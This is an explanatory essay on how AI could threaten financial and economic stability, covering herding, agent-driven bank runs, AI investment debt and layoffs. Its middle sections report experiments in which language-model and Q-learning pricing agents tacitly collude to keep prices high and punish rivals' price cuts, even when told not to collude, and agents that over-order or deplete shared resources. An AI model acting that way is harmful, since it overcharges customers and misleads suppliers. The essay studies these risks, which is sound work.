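Economists call sales complementary when each one gives others more reason to sell. Researchers quoted in Axios' *How artificial intelligence could upend global financial stability* (2023) expected AI to strengthen these complementarities by spreading the best methods of measuring risk. Every bank would then measure risk better, but because they would all use the same method, they would all sell on the same day. However, AI's speed can also help prices recover sooner, if AI systems quickly identify a shock as minor and buy from those who panic.

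Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, repeated several of these concerns in Milan on 16 November 2026. According to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*, he warned that AI models could produce herding in markets and that self-learning programs could manipulate markets. He also said AI agents acting for bank customers could speed up a run. According to TNOnline's *Fed*, he explained that agents could detect a better interest rate, or a sign of trouble at a bank, and move the money at once.

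Bank runs are already fast without AI agents. Customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion on 9 March 2023 and asked for about $100 billion more the next day, together over four-fifths of its deposits. Agents might make more of a difference to ordinary savers, who often leave their money where it is because deposit insurance protects it and moving it is a nuisance. If agents moved the money for them, a bank could lose insured deposits to a rival that pays slightly more interest, even when nobody doubts that the bank is sound.

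Barr's speech is a warning from a senior official, not new evidence. CNA also reports that 87% of the people the Federal Reserve surveyed for its latest stability report named AI as a notable risk. The worries CNA lists are cyberattacks, complex financing linked to AI, and a broad fall in share prices if AI earnings slow, not herding by AI traders. Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Warns AI Investment Reversal Could Trigger ‘Self-Reinforcing Fire Sales’* reports that Barr connected hedge funds' borrowing to "self-reinforcing fire sales", but there too he was concerned about a collapse in AI investment, and he described the large banks' high capital as a protection.

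Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank is using simulations to study AI's effects on the financial system and working with other countries to understand how AI agents might herd in markets.

### An attempt to measure the danger

*Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk: A Unified Model*, an unreviewed preprint by Shuchen Meng and Xupeng Chen from April 2026, combines several of these mechanisms. In their model, AI traders share part of their forecasting error. Their trades move prices, and developers then retrain the AI on those prices, which can appear to confirm the error. Meanwhile, human traders lose their skills, which makes it hard for firms to stop using AI later.

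In the preprint's model, feedback multiplies losses by 1/(1 − r), where r is the strength of the feedback. With r = 0.2, a loss of 10 becomes 12.5, and with r = 0.5 it becomes 20. The value of r rises with the share of institutions that use AI, the similarity of their errors, and the effect of their forecasts on what they forecast. If the forecasts have no such effect, r is zero, and shared errors make prices more volatile without multiplying losses. The debts of the hedge funds in the earlier example are enough to cause a spiral, even without retraining.

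In their preprint, Meng and Chen estimate r from 99.5 million records of shareholdings that American investment managers reported between 2013 and 2024. The filings don't show who uses AI, so Meng and Chen infer that about 70% of institutions do because their holdings have become more alike. But holdings can also converge because more managers follow the same share index, and the estimate depends on assuming the link between AI and similarity that it is supposed to test.

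The preprint's equations also contradict its claim that AI makes the market shallower, meaning less able to absorb large trades without much change in price. The preprint defines one term as the inverse of market depth, but this term falls as AI spreads, which should mean that the market becomes deeper. Its estimate of how much AI multiplies losses therefore deserves little weight until someone has resolved this contradiction and measured AI use directly.

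### Could AI make markets safer?

The Bank of England also describes how AI could prevent crises. Traders could respond to new information sooner and more accurately, so prices would fall less when bad news arrived. Funds could measure their risks better and avoid taking on too much debt. Investment managers could tailor each client's portfolio more closely, which would make investors' holdings less alike.

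AI may also improve lending. Hansen and Lee cite a 2024 study by Li and others, which found that lenders using AI credit scoring could approve more applicants from under-served groups and still reduce defaults. A lender with fewer bad loans has more capital left when a recession comes. But lower defaults in a study don't show how the model will perform in a recession unless the study's data cover one.

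In Hansen and Lee's simulations, AI traders without the extra instructions brought prices to their true value faster than people did, even when people made up half the market. This supports the claim that AI can make prices more accurate in ordinary trading. Whether a crisis happens depends more on what happens when the models are wrong and on how many of the firms using them have to sell.

Better risk control could reduce the number of forced sellers. If the fund in the first example had put 12.5 of its own money into its 100 of bonds, instead of 10, a 2% fall in bond prices would leave it with equity of 10.5. It could then hold up to 105 of bonds, so it would not have to sell any. But if its lenders trusted the new risk system enough to raise the limit to twelve times equity, and the fund borrowed all it could, the same fall would force it to sell 22% of its bonds instead of 18%.

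## What happens when firms' AI systems deal with one another?

Hedge funds that sell the same bonds unintentionally hurt one another by lowering the price. Firms also use AI to respond to other firms' systems. A shop's pricing program watches a rival's prices, and a factory's buying agent bargains with a supplier's selling agent. These systems may coordinate too well, as when two sellers' programs both keep prices high and customers pay more. Economists call this tacit collusion if the sellers never agreed to it. The systems may also fail to coordinate, which leaves all the firms using them worse off.

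Cooperation between firms' AI systems can be good or bad for everyone else. If two shops' programs undercut each other until neither shop makes much money, they have failed to cooperate, but their customers benefit from the lower prices.

### How a pricing program comes to punish price cuts

Suppose two shops each choose a high or a low price every week. Each earns 150 if both choose the high price and 100 if both choose the low one. If they differ, the cheaper shop earns 180 and the other earns 60. In any single week, a shop earns more with the low price, whatever its rival does. But the shops compete every week, and if one cuts its price, the other may do the same the next week.

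Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether programs could discover this by trial and error. They used Q-learning, the same method as the trading programs in the simulations by Dou and colleagues. Here each program's table has a row for every combination of last period's prices and a column for every price it could charge now. Each cell holds an estimate of all the profit that will follow from charging that price, with later profit counting for less. After charging a price, the program updates the cell it used:

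new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this period + δ × best estimate in the next row)

Here α is the weight on the latest result, and δ is the weight on profit one period later.

In the example of the two shops, let δ be 0.95. Suppose that at some stage both programs charge the high price if the two shops charged the same price last week, and the low price if they didn't. The correct estimates would then be as follows.

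| Last week's prices | Value of charging the high price | Value of charging the low price |
|---|---|---|
| Both high | 3,000 | 2,982.5 |
| One high, one low | 2,862.5 | 2,950 |
| Both low | 3,000 | 2,982.5 |

A shop that cuts its price gains 30 in the first week. Both shops then charge the low price for a week, which costs the first shop 50, or 47.5 after the discount for delay. The week after that, both return to the high price. Overall, the first shop loses 17.5 by cutting its price.

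The rival's low price acts as a punishment, although nobody programmed it to punish. The rival's program charges the low price because its table gives that price a higher value than the high price whenever last week's prices differed. A high price that week would earn the rival only 60, since the first shop is still charging the low price.

Experience also corrects a program that overestimates the value of price cuts. Suppose its estimate for a cut is 3,010 and α is 0.15. The first trial lowers the estimate to about 3,006, and the third takes it below 3,000. After that, the program charges the high price except when it experiments.

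The programs that Calvano and colleagues built could choose among 15 prices, so each table had 225 rows and 3,375 cells. Nearly all the programs eventually settled, usually at prices between the competitive price and the monopoly price, which is the price a single owner of both firms would choose. If one firm cut its price, both charged less for a while and then gradually returned to their earlier prices.

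To measure how far profits had risen, the study used a profit-gain index:

(profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The index is 0 when firms earn what they would under competition and 1 when they earn as much as a monopolist would. If competitive profit is 100, monopoly profit is 150 and firms earn 140, the index is 40/50, or 0.8. Calvano and colleagues found averages between 0.7 and 0.9 across a wide range of settings for learning and experimentation.

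High prices alone don't prove collusion, because a program that has learned badly may also charge too much. To test for collusion, Calvano and colleagues reduced δ, the weight the programs gave to future profits. In the example of the two shops, the threat of a low price next week no longer deters a price cut when δ falls below 0.6, because 50δ is then less than the 30 gained from the cut. In the experiment, lowering δ to 0.35 reduced the index from over 0.8 to 0.16. This suggests that the high prices depended largely on the threat of punishment.

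The programs learned slowly, taking an average of 850,000 periods to settle with mid-range settings. A shop that changed its price once a day would wait more than 2,300 years, and one that changed it every minute would wait about 19 months. Prices began to rise much earlier, but few firms would let a program experiment on their customers for so long. A firm could train the program in a simulation instead, but it would have to guess how its rivals' programs behave.

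### Evidence from German petrol stations

Real markets provide less evidence, because firms rarely disclose how they set prices. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They didn't know which stations had bought it, so they looked for stations whose pricing behaviour changed abruptly. Most of the changes came at about the time the software spread.

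A station that buys software may differ from its neighbours in other ways, such as having a more ambitious manager. To reduce this problem, the study used adoption decisions made at each chain's headquarters, which are less likely to reflect conditions at one station.

Margins rose after stations adopted the software, but only at stations with competitors nearby. In local markets with two stations, Assad and colleagues found that margins rose only if both had adopted it. In a draft from August 2020, they put that rise at 28% and found that it began about a year after both stations had the software. If the software had simply forecast demand better, margins should also have risen at stations without rivals and at stations whose only rival didn't have it.

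The pattern therefore fits tacit collusion, and the delay fits programs that take time to learn. But the evidence that the firms adopted the software is indirect, and nobody outside the firms could inspect it. Programs that followed a rival's price increases by a fixed rule could have produced much the same margins without learning.

### Language models as price setters

A language model can set prices without first being trained in the market. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports that several airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have adopted generative AI pricing tools. To see what such tools might do, the three economists had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for competing firms in a simulated market almost identical to the one Calvano and colleagues had used.

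In each of 300 periods, each copy received past prices, its own sales and profits, and its notes from the previous period. The instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and did not mention collusion or describe how demand worked. The two copies could not message each other.

Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. In the first, they repeated that the model should not do anything to undermine profitability. In the second, they noted that pricing below the competitor usually increases the quantity sold. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level, but prices were higher with the first, and profits were close to those of a monopoly. A manager could easily choose the first version without thinking of collusion.

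The models' notes contain a clue to the cause. Of the 88,419 sentences in their plans, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. Because a model's stated reasons may not drive its choices, Fish and colleagues went back to early points in the runs, replaced a model's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and restarted the simulation. The model then set substantially higher prices. The notes mention price wars too rarely for avoiding them to be the whole explanation, but it does seem to contribute.

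Fish and colleagues report that the findings also hold for GPT-5.2, a much newer model. Some other models collude less. Garra (2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*. Under the first version of the instructions, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% ended above the monopoly price. Under the second version, the average price was slightly below the competitive level.

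Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested models in a different kind of market, where two firms decide how much of several goods to produce and can collude by each leaving some goods to the other. Severe collusion occurred in half of 90 runs. Adding a written ban on collusion to the models' instructions did not reliably reduce it, so firms can't rely on such instructions to make their agents compete.

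### Do different AI systems also keep prices high?

Two copies of one model may cooperate unusually easily because they respond to the market in the same way. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, therefore made the sellers differ. They instructed "patient" sellers to value future profits and "short-sighted" sellers to consider only the current period. Using a downloadable version of DeepSeek-R1, they ran each combination of sellers ten times, for up to 1,000 periods per run.

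| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient models | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One sees its rival's past prices, the other doesn't | 7% |
| A patient model and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient models | 36% |
| Four patient models | 11% |
| Five patient models | 3% |

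A short-sighted seller has little reason to give up a sale now to avoid a price war later, and a seller that can't see its rival's prices can't reliably punish a cut. Differences in patience or in access to price data therefore weaken the threat of retaliation that keeps prices high, but a difference in model size does not. In the runs with a larger and a smaller model, the larger one tended to set a high price and the smaller one to follow.

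The last two rows overstate how close extra competitors brought prices to the competitive level. Keppo and colleagues measured every price against 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, but the competitive price is lower when there are more sellers. The same demand formula gives 1.33 for four sellers and about 1.31 for five. Compared with those figures, prices were about 23% too high with four sellers and about 15% too high with five.

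Competing firms are also likely to buy AI from different developers. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested this case in markets with four sellers, using the cheapest current models from four companies. Each of 11 combinations was run 20 times, for 200 periods each time. The competitive price in these markets is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05.

| Models running the four firms | Profit-gain index | Average price |
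|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 |

Mixing the models did not reliably lower prices. The index averaged 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in markets where every firm used the same model, a difference that chance could explain. The market with one of each model came closest to competition, while Gemini and Claude together earned nearly as much as a monopoly. After a correction for testing seven mixtures, though, no mixture differed significantly from what its component models did alone. The differences between the models are better established. Lee also found that in mixed markets Gemini tended to keep prices high, while DeepSeek charged slightly less and took more of the profit.

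Firms that use different models may therefore still charge high prices, though the variety can help against shared errors. Differences in the firms' goals or in the information available to them seem to matter more than which developer made their models.

All of these experiments except the test by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues simulate essentially the same market, with the same demand formula and the same costs, so they are less independent of one another than one might assume from their number. No new competitor can enter that market, and no large customer can bargain for a discount. Fish and colleagues found similar behaviour in auctions and when they varied demand, so the result doesn't depend entirely on one formula. But the experiments can't show how much prices would rise in a market where high profits attract new sellers.

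### RealPage and the rent software

The best-known legal case over pricing software involved a more direct link between competitors. In August 2024 the US Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage, an American company whose software recommends rents to landlords. They alleged that rival landlords gave RealPage private data about their rents and leases, which the software used to recommend rents to all of them. According to the complaint, RealPage had about 80% of the market for such software. The company denied wrongdoing and said landlords were free to reject its recommendations.

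The Justice Department and RealPage announced a settlement in November 2025. It bars RealPage's software from using private data from competing landlords when it recommends a rent, and lets the company train its models on such data only if it is at least 12 months old. RealPage also had to remove or redesign features that limited price cuts, and accept a court-appointed monitor. It paid no fine and did not admit wrongdoing. In tenants' separate lawsuits, more than two dozen landlords had by then agreed to pay over $141 million in total.

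Because of the settlement, no court in the federal case ruled on whether the software had broken the law. The economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim estimate that it cost tenants about $25 a month per flat, while the White House's economic advisers put the figure at $70. Both estimates rely on models of what rents would have been without the software.

Antitrust law usually targets agreements between competitors. Landlords who knowingly send their data to a common adviser come much closer to an agreement than two programs that have learned on their own to avoid price cuts. The settlement therefore gives little guidance on the behaviour that Calvano and colleagues observed.

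Prices may also rise when firms' pricing programs never look at a competitor's price. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) studies programs that each estimate how their own sales respond to their own price, then charge the price that seems most profitable. Suppose a landlord who raises the rent by €10 loses ten tenants, six of them to a rival. If the rival raises its rent by €10 at the same time, the landlord loses only four. A program that uses only its own records may conclude that tenants hardly care about price, and raise the rent again. If the rival's program makes the same mistake, their rents keep rising together, which seems to confirm each program's wrong estimate.

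Baek and colleagues prove that firms' pricing programs settle above the competitive level when the firms begin by trying out similar prices that are all above or all below that level. If two firms start with the same average price, somewhere between the competitive and monopoly levels, their prices stay there. If they start below the competitive level or above the monopoly level, they end at the monopoly price. Simulations based on the rental market around Boston gave similar results. The programs do not punish rivals for undercutting them, so a ban on sharing data would not prevent this outcome.

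### When agents fail their own users

Collusion benefits the firms whose systems take part in it, whereas a coordination failure harms them. Suppose two factories need 100 parts each, but their supplier has only 150 and divides them in proportion to the orders. Each part earns a factory €10. A factory's buying agent can order 100 parts, or order 200 to get a larger share and later pay €100 to cancel the undelivered parts. The table shows what one factory earns.

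| | Rival's agent orders 100 | Rival's agent orders 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent orders 100 | €750 | €500 |
| Agent orders 200 | €900 | €650 |

Ordering 200 earns more whatever the rival does, so both agents do it. Each factory receives 75 parts, as it would have if both had ordered honestly, but ends up €100 poorer. Neither agent has malfunctioned, and a test of either one alone would show it serving its owner well.

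The damage can also reach other firms. The supplier receives orders for 400 parts when the factories need only 200. If it believes the orders, it may build a new production line that nobody needs. Human buyers have long padded their orders in shortages, but agents could change their orders many times a day and spread the false signal faster. Agents might also find a remedy more easily, such as a contract that fines either side for excess orders.

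*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) sorts such problems into three classes. Miscoordination occurs when agents want the same result but choose actions that don't fit together. For example, a buyer's agent may wait for an invoice before paying, while the seller's agent waits for payment before sending one. Conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate, as the two buying agents did. Collusion is cooperation that harms others. Miscoordination and conflict are both coordination failures in the sense used here.

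Ordinary software has already had serious coordination failures. Amazon's cloud failure in October 2025 happened because two automatic processes interfered with each other, even though they were much simpler than AI agents and had the same owner and purpose.

### Experiments with markets and shared resources

Lee's pricing experiment produced coordination failures as well as collusion. In four of the 20 markets with only Gemini models, every seller stayed at its opening price of 3.00, far above the monopoly price. So many customers left that each firm earned less than half the profit it would have made under competition. The models' notes described this as a stable cooperative arrangement. In most of the markets with only GPT models, prices drifted to around 3 and never settled. Customers overpaid and sellers lost money too, so the profit-gain index for those markets is negative even though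 their prices were the highest of all.

In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft researchers simulated a market in which AI agents for 100 customers looked for restaurants or home repairs and dealt with agents for 300 businesses. With ideal search tools, the best models found deals close to the best available, but they did much worse as the market grew. All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, so a fast reply was worth 10 to 30 times as much to a business as a better offer.

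In a real market, this bias would give every business a reason to spend money on faster replies instead of better food or repairs. If they all did, none would gain an advantage, and customers would get worse service. The experiment did not let businesses invest in speed, so it shows the incentive but not whether businesses would compete this way. Developers can also train the bias out of their models, and have a commercial reason to, because people will stop using an agent that makes bad purchases.

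In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Giorgio Piatti and co-authors tested how AI agents share a limited resource. Five agents fish in a lake that starts with 100 tonnes of fish, and the fish left at the end of each month double, up to that limit. Each agent can therefore take 10 tonnes a month indefinitely. If each takes 12 instead, 40 tonnes remain after the first month and double to 80. After the second month, 20 remain and double to 40, which is less than the 60 tonnes the agents would take in the third.

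In tests of 15 language models on three kinds of shared resource, even the best model kept the resource from running out in fewer than 54% of runs. The agents did better when they could talk to one another, and when they were prompted to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may plan further ahead. Better planning would help an agent that doesn't realise it is emptying the lake. It would help less with the two factories, where even an agent that fully understands the situation earns more by ordering too much.

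### When would high prices become a systemic failure?

If pricing software adds $25 or $70 a month to millions of rents, it does widespread harm, but it doesn't stop the housing market from working. Tenants pay landlords more, and people still live in the flats. Higher profits may make sellers less likely to fail. High prices would become a systemic failure only if they stopped many customers from buying or many sellers from operating.

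The harm from tacit collusion depends largely on how much of buyers' costs the product makes up. Suppose a factory has sales of 100 and costs of 95, of which 10 is electricity. If power companies' AI systems keep the price of electricity 22% above the competitive level, the same increase that the two patient models sustained in the experiment by Keppo and colleagues, the factory's costs rise by 2.2 and it stays profitable. If electricity makes up 40 of its costs, they rise by 8.8 and the factory loses money. In a region full of such factories, many could close at the same time and default on their loans. Darius and colleagues include tacit collusion in an energy market among their scenarios for a smart grid. However, regulators watch power prices closely and would probably notice a rise of that size.

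A sudden end to collusion could also cause trouble. Suppose each of the two shops from the first example has grown used to earning 150 a week and has taken on loan payments of 120 a week. The vendor of their pricing software then releases an update that cuts prices. Each shop now earns 100 and can't pay its lender. Customers benefit from the lower prices, and two defaults won't hurt a large bank. But if thousands of shops had borrowed in the same way and received the same update, their lenders would face all the losses at once. This scenario is hypothetical, and the pricing experiments can't test it because none of their simulated firms has debt.

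## Could AI's effects on jobs or investment cause an economic crisis?

Those shops got into trouble because they had borrowed against profits that then disappeared. The companies that build data centres for AI have borrowed far more, against profits they mostly haven't earned yet. If customers pay less for AI than investors expect, construction could stop, lenders could lose money and the economy could go into recession. A crisis could also start if AI is so useful that firms replace workers faster than those workers find other jobs, because households would then spend less and some would miss their loan payments.

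In both cases, the firms that use AI are making ordinary buying decisions. In the first, they pay too little for AI for its builders to earn an adequate return, and in the second, they replace much of their staff with it.

### Who pays for the data centres?

Large technology companies used to pay for most of their investments with cash from their businesses. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) explain that AI costs too much for that, so the companies increasingly borrow. The BIS estimates that the five largest hyperscalers, the companies with the biggest cloud data centres, will spend over $1 trillion on AI across 2025 and 2026 (Fortune, 2026).

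Suppose the buildings and equipment last six years on average and investors want an 8% return. The $1 trillion investment then has to bring in about $216 billion a year after electricity, staff and other running costs. If the buildings and equipment last only four years, the figure rises to $302 billion.

Most of the borrowing so far has been through bonds, which are loans that investors can trade. BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) puts hyperscalers' bond sales for 2025 at more than $100 billion, mostly with over five years to run. Realtid's *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk* summarises newer figures from the November 2026 financial stability review of the European Central Bank (ECB). By then, the hyperscalers had sold over $200 billion of bonds in 2026 in the American market alone, and most of them were spending more on AI infrastructure than their operations brought in.

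Other money comes from private credit, which is loans made by investment funds instead of banks. These loans are hard to sell, and their terms are usually confidential. According to Realtid's *ECB varnar*, ECB vice-president Boris Vujčić said in November that private credit was financing more and more AI infrastructure, which raised concerns about heavy debt, poor transparency, and links to banks and insurers.

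A hyperscaler can also keep the debt for a data centre out of its own accounts. A separate company raises some money from investors, borrows most of the cost, builds the data centre and rents it to the hyperscaler. The separate company owes the debt and repays it with the hyperscaler's rent. In October 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook, used this method for a data centre in Louisiana. Funds managed by Blue Owl Capital took 80% of the venture, investors lent it about $27 billion, and Meta agreed to rent the site for an initial four years. Meta also promised to compensate the investors, up to a limit, if it stopped renting the site and the site had lost value.

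The ECB estimates that the big technology companies had more than $4 trillion in off-balance-sheet commitments at the end of June 2026, considerably more than the debts on their balance sheets. Such commitments can include future rent and purchases as well as borrowing, so the $4 trillion isn't all borrowed money.

Finally, some suppliers finance their own customers. Bentzien, in *Vujcic*, quotes the ECB vice-president's example of chipmakers and cloud providers that invest in AI developers, which in return commit to buy their hardware and services. If a chipmaker invests $10 million in a developer and the developer spends it on chips, the chipmaker reports $10 million in sales, although no outside customer has paid anything. The arrangement can make sense if the developer later finds customers. Until then, investors who judge demand for AI by the chipmaker's sales will overestimate it. If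 the developer fails, the chipmaker loses both a customer and its investment.

The ECB also warns that many of the debts will outlast the chips they paid for. Suppose a company borrows 100 at 5% interest to buy chips that will be obsolete in five years, and repays the loan in equal yearly instalments over ten years. After five years, it still owes 56 and has to buy new chips.

### What happens if AI profits disappoint?

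A small change in expectations can move share prices a lot. Suppose a share pays its owner 3 a year, investors want a return of 8%, and they expect the payment to grow by 5% a year. The share is worth 3/(0.08 − 0.05), or 100. If investors now expect growth of 4%, it is worth 3/(0.08 − 0.04), or 75. The share has lost a quarter of its value even though the company's earnings have not fallen.

Share prices in 2026 reflected expectations of strong growth. *The AI boom* (Andersson, Breckenfelder and colleagues, 2026) found that American shares were close to their highest level on record relative to average past earnings. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) lists disappointing news about the speed and form of AI adoption as one possible trigger for a fall in share prices. The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026) mentions two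 others from the same review: competition from cheaper AI models and worries about financing. Disappointing news about adoption is plausible, since only 37% of the respondents in McKinsey's survey attributed any operating profit to AI.

The fall could hurt people who own no AI shares. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in July, warns that hedge funds have borrowed much more to buy shares, and that many investors hold similar positions in a few AI companies. Forced sales would deepen the fall, as they did for the bond funds described earlier. One American hedge fund, Situational Awareness, nearly collapsed that month. Realtid reports that its assets shrank from about $45 billion to $10 billion after its bets on AI, made with borrowed money, went wrong.

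Lenders would become more cautious too. A company that invests more than it earns needs new money every year, and lower share prices make it harder to raise that money by selling shares. If lenders then demand 8% interest instead of 5%, some planned data centres would no longer be profitable. Hyperscalers would cancel them, and chipmakers, builders and power companies would lose orders. If AI investment makes up 2% of an economy and halves, total spending falls by 1% even before anyone defaults, though the countries that make the chips would bear part of that loss. The BIS compares the boom with earlier investment booms that ended in recessions.

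The next losses fall on investors who hold the debt. Suppose a private credit fund has loans worth 100, half of which it financed by borrowing from a bank. If the loans lose 20 in value, the fund's investors lose 20 and the bank loses nothing. But the fund then has less to lend, and may refuse to renew a loan to a healthy manufacturer unconnected to AI. If many funds do this at once, the fall in AI profits has become systemic because it has interrupted a financial service.

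American technology and AI companies account for between 16% and 26% of the shares held by funds and other non-bank investors in the euro area, depending on the type of investor, according to ECB figures in Realtid. A 40% fall in those companies' shares would therefore reduce the value of these investors' shareholdings by 6% to 10%, even if no other shares fell. The ECB considers the area's banks well placed, with high capital and little direct exposure to AI. It worries more that banks get some of their financing from funds, which might withdraw it to pay clients who want their money back.

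### How bad could an AI bust be?

In the Bank of England's hypothetical case, a fall in AI shares leads to a sharp fall across stock markets, especially in America, and then spreads to Britain. AJ Bell's *Rapid AI advances raising financial stability risks* reports the Bank's estimate that this could lower UK GDP by as much as 2.2 percentage points, or about £66 billion in an economy that produces roughly £3 trillion a year. For comparison, UK GDP fell by about 6% in the recession of 2008–09.

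The 2.2 points are an upper estimate that assumes prices fall, not a forecast that they will. Such estimates are also sensitive to how people react. Suppose a market crash costs households the equivalent of 40% of a year's GDP. If they cut their yearly spending by 3% of that loss, GDP falls by 1.2%. If they cut it by 5% of the loss, GDP falls by 2%, and by more if banks also lend less. The Bank's July report describes British banks as well capitalised and household and company debts as low by past standards, so a recession of that size could happen without the financial system failing.

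Two earlier busts show why it matters whether investment is financed with shares or debt. American technology shares lost more than three-quarters of their value between 2000 and 2002, but the recession was mild and most banks were fine, because the losses fell mainly on shareholders. Losses on American mortgages caused a global crisis in 2008 because they fell on banks and other heavily indebted institutions. Realtid reports that the ECB compares the rapid move into debt to finance AI with both episodes, but does not call AI a bubble. Vujčić said the ECB had mostly worried about share prices a year earlier and now also worried about debt.

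Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, is less worried about the debt. In a paper for an ECB conference, he argues that hyperscalers' bonds are fundamentally sound because the companies have strong and varied cash flows and are spending the money on assets with long useful lives (Slok, 2026). Rating agencies broadly agree. They often rate these companies AA- or higher, above most European companies, according to an ECB blog post, which adds that the assumptions behind the ratings may not hold. Bond investors also seem to have doubts, since by November they were demanding more interest from the hyperscalers, relative to other companies with the same rating, than before.

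Slok is probably right about Amazon or Microsoft, which could repay their bonds out of businesses that existed before the AI boom. His point about long useful lives holds for buildings and power connections but not for chips. It also doesn't cover the separate companies that own a single data centre or the AI developers that are not yet profitable. Slok does worry about how much long-term debt investors have to absorb from governments and technology companies combined. The ECB also warns that AI borrowing could push up governments' costs or crowd out other investment, though in July the Bank of England saw little evidence of crowding out.

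ECB simulations in May were also fairly reassuring. The Financial Times' *ECB says private-credit fuelled AI boom poses risk to financial system* reports that a severe global shock to private credit caused only "limited" direct losses at euro area institutions in the simulations. The ECB warned about what might happen if those institutions' exposure kept growing rapidly. Direct losses also exclude the harm to borrowers, such as a manufacturer that can't renew its loan.

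Governments might find it harder to help than they did in 2008. The Bank of England points out that investors' expectation that AI will raise growth supports their confidence in government debt. If that growth looks less likely, governments may have to pay more to borrow just when they need to support the economy.

### Why firms might replace too many workers

Now suppose that AI works as well as its builders hope. A firm that replaces a worker with AI saves her wage, and she spends less. Most of the lost sales fall on other firms, because she bought most things from them. Economists call this a demand externality. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, use a formal model to show how it can lead firms to replace more workers than is good even for the firms themselves.

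Suppose ten identical firms sell to the same public. Each employs a worker who earns €40,000 a year, and AI can do her job for €20,000. If one firm replaces its worker, she finds other work that pays €10,000, so her income falls by €30,000. She spends 80% of her income on the ten firms' products, so together they lose €24,000 in sales. The firm that replaced her saves €20,000 and bears only a tenth of the lost sales, €2,400, which leaves it €17,600 better off. If all ten firms do the same, each saves €20,000 but loses €24,000 in sales, which leaves it €4,000 worse off.

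In general, let S be the saving from replacing one worker, D the demand that all the firms together lose as a result, and N the number of firms. A firm gains by replacing the worker if S is more than D/N, but the firms gain as a group only if S is more than D. They are in a trap when S is between D/N and D. A single firm faces no trap, because it bears the whole loss itself. With a hundred firms, each would replace a worker to save as little as €241. The firms in the model foresee the fall in demand but replace workers anyway, because a firm that holds back loses nearly as many sales as the others and saves nothing.

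How much of this would happen in a real economy depends on how well the model's premises hold. The first is that new jobs or government support replace only part of the income displaced workers lose. If the worker in the example quickly found a job at her old wage, D would be zero.

A second premise is that the owners of firms spend less on the products than workers do. In the simplest version of the model, they spend nothing. But when the worker leaves, the firm keeps €20,000 of her €40,000 and the AI supplier gets the other €20,000. If the people who receive this money spend just 10% of it on the ten firms' products, the firms lose €20,000 of sales instead of €24,000 and break even. If the recipients spend more, the firms gain as a group, though the worker is still poorer.

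The example also treats every euro of lost sales as a euro of lost profit. That is roughly true for a software company, whose costs hardly change with each sale, but a bakery that sells less bread also buys less flour. If firms save half a euro in costs for every euro of lost sales, the shared loss falls to €12,000 and the trap disappears. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe their model as deliberately stripped down. It is best read as an explanation of why firms wouldn't stop themselves if demand began to fall, not as evidence that demand will fall.

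### The Citrini scenario

In February 2026 Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a scenario written as if in June 2028. By then American unemployment has reached 10.2% and share prices are 38% below their peak. Citrini called it a thought experiment, not a prediction, but it brought the idea of an AI jobs crisis to many investors.

Citrini's scenario begins with AI agents that can do much office work for far less than a person costs. Firms dismiss staff, their profits rise, and they spend the savings on more AI instead of new employees. The dismissed workers had good salaries and accounted for a large share of consumer spending, so sales fall. Firms with falling sales then buy still more AI to save money. Output stays high in the official statistics, but the income from it goes to people who spend little of it. Citrini calls this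 "ghost GDP".

Meanwhile, AI agents shop on behalf of consumers and find the cheapest option every time, which destroys the profits of companies that rely on customers' habits or impatience. Software companies lose sales because their customers can build their own tools, and the companies default on loans from private credit funds. Investors then start to doubt that mortgages will be repaid. The borrowers had excellent credit when they took out their loans, but their jobs no longer exist. The government reacts too slowly, partly because its revenue depends on taxing wages.

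Some of these steps have a basis in fact. In the McKinsey survey, some organisations had already chosen to build software with AI instead of buying it. Unemployment has also risen about as fast before. The American rate was 4.3% in January 2026, and in Citrini's scenario it rises by about six points in two and a half years. After December 2007, it rose from 5% to 10% in less than two years.

A 7% fall in hiring would be enough to cause such a rise, even without mass layoffs, if people kept leaving their jobs at the same rate. Six percent of the American labour force is about 10 million people, or some 350,000 a month until June 2028. That monthly figure is 7% of the roughly 5 million people American firms hire each month, and a similar number leave their jobs.

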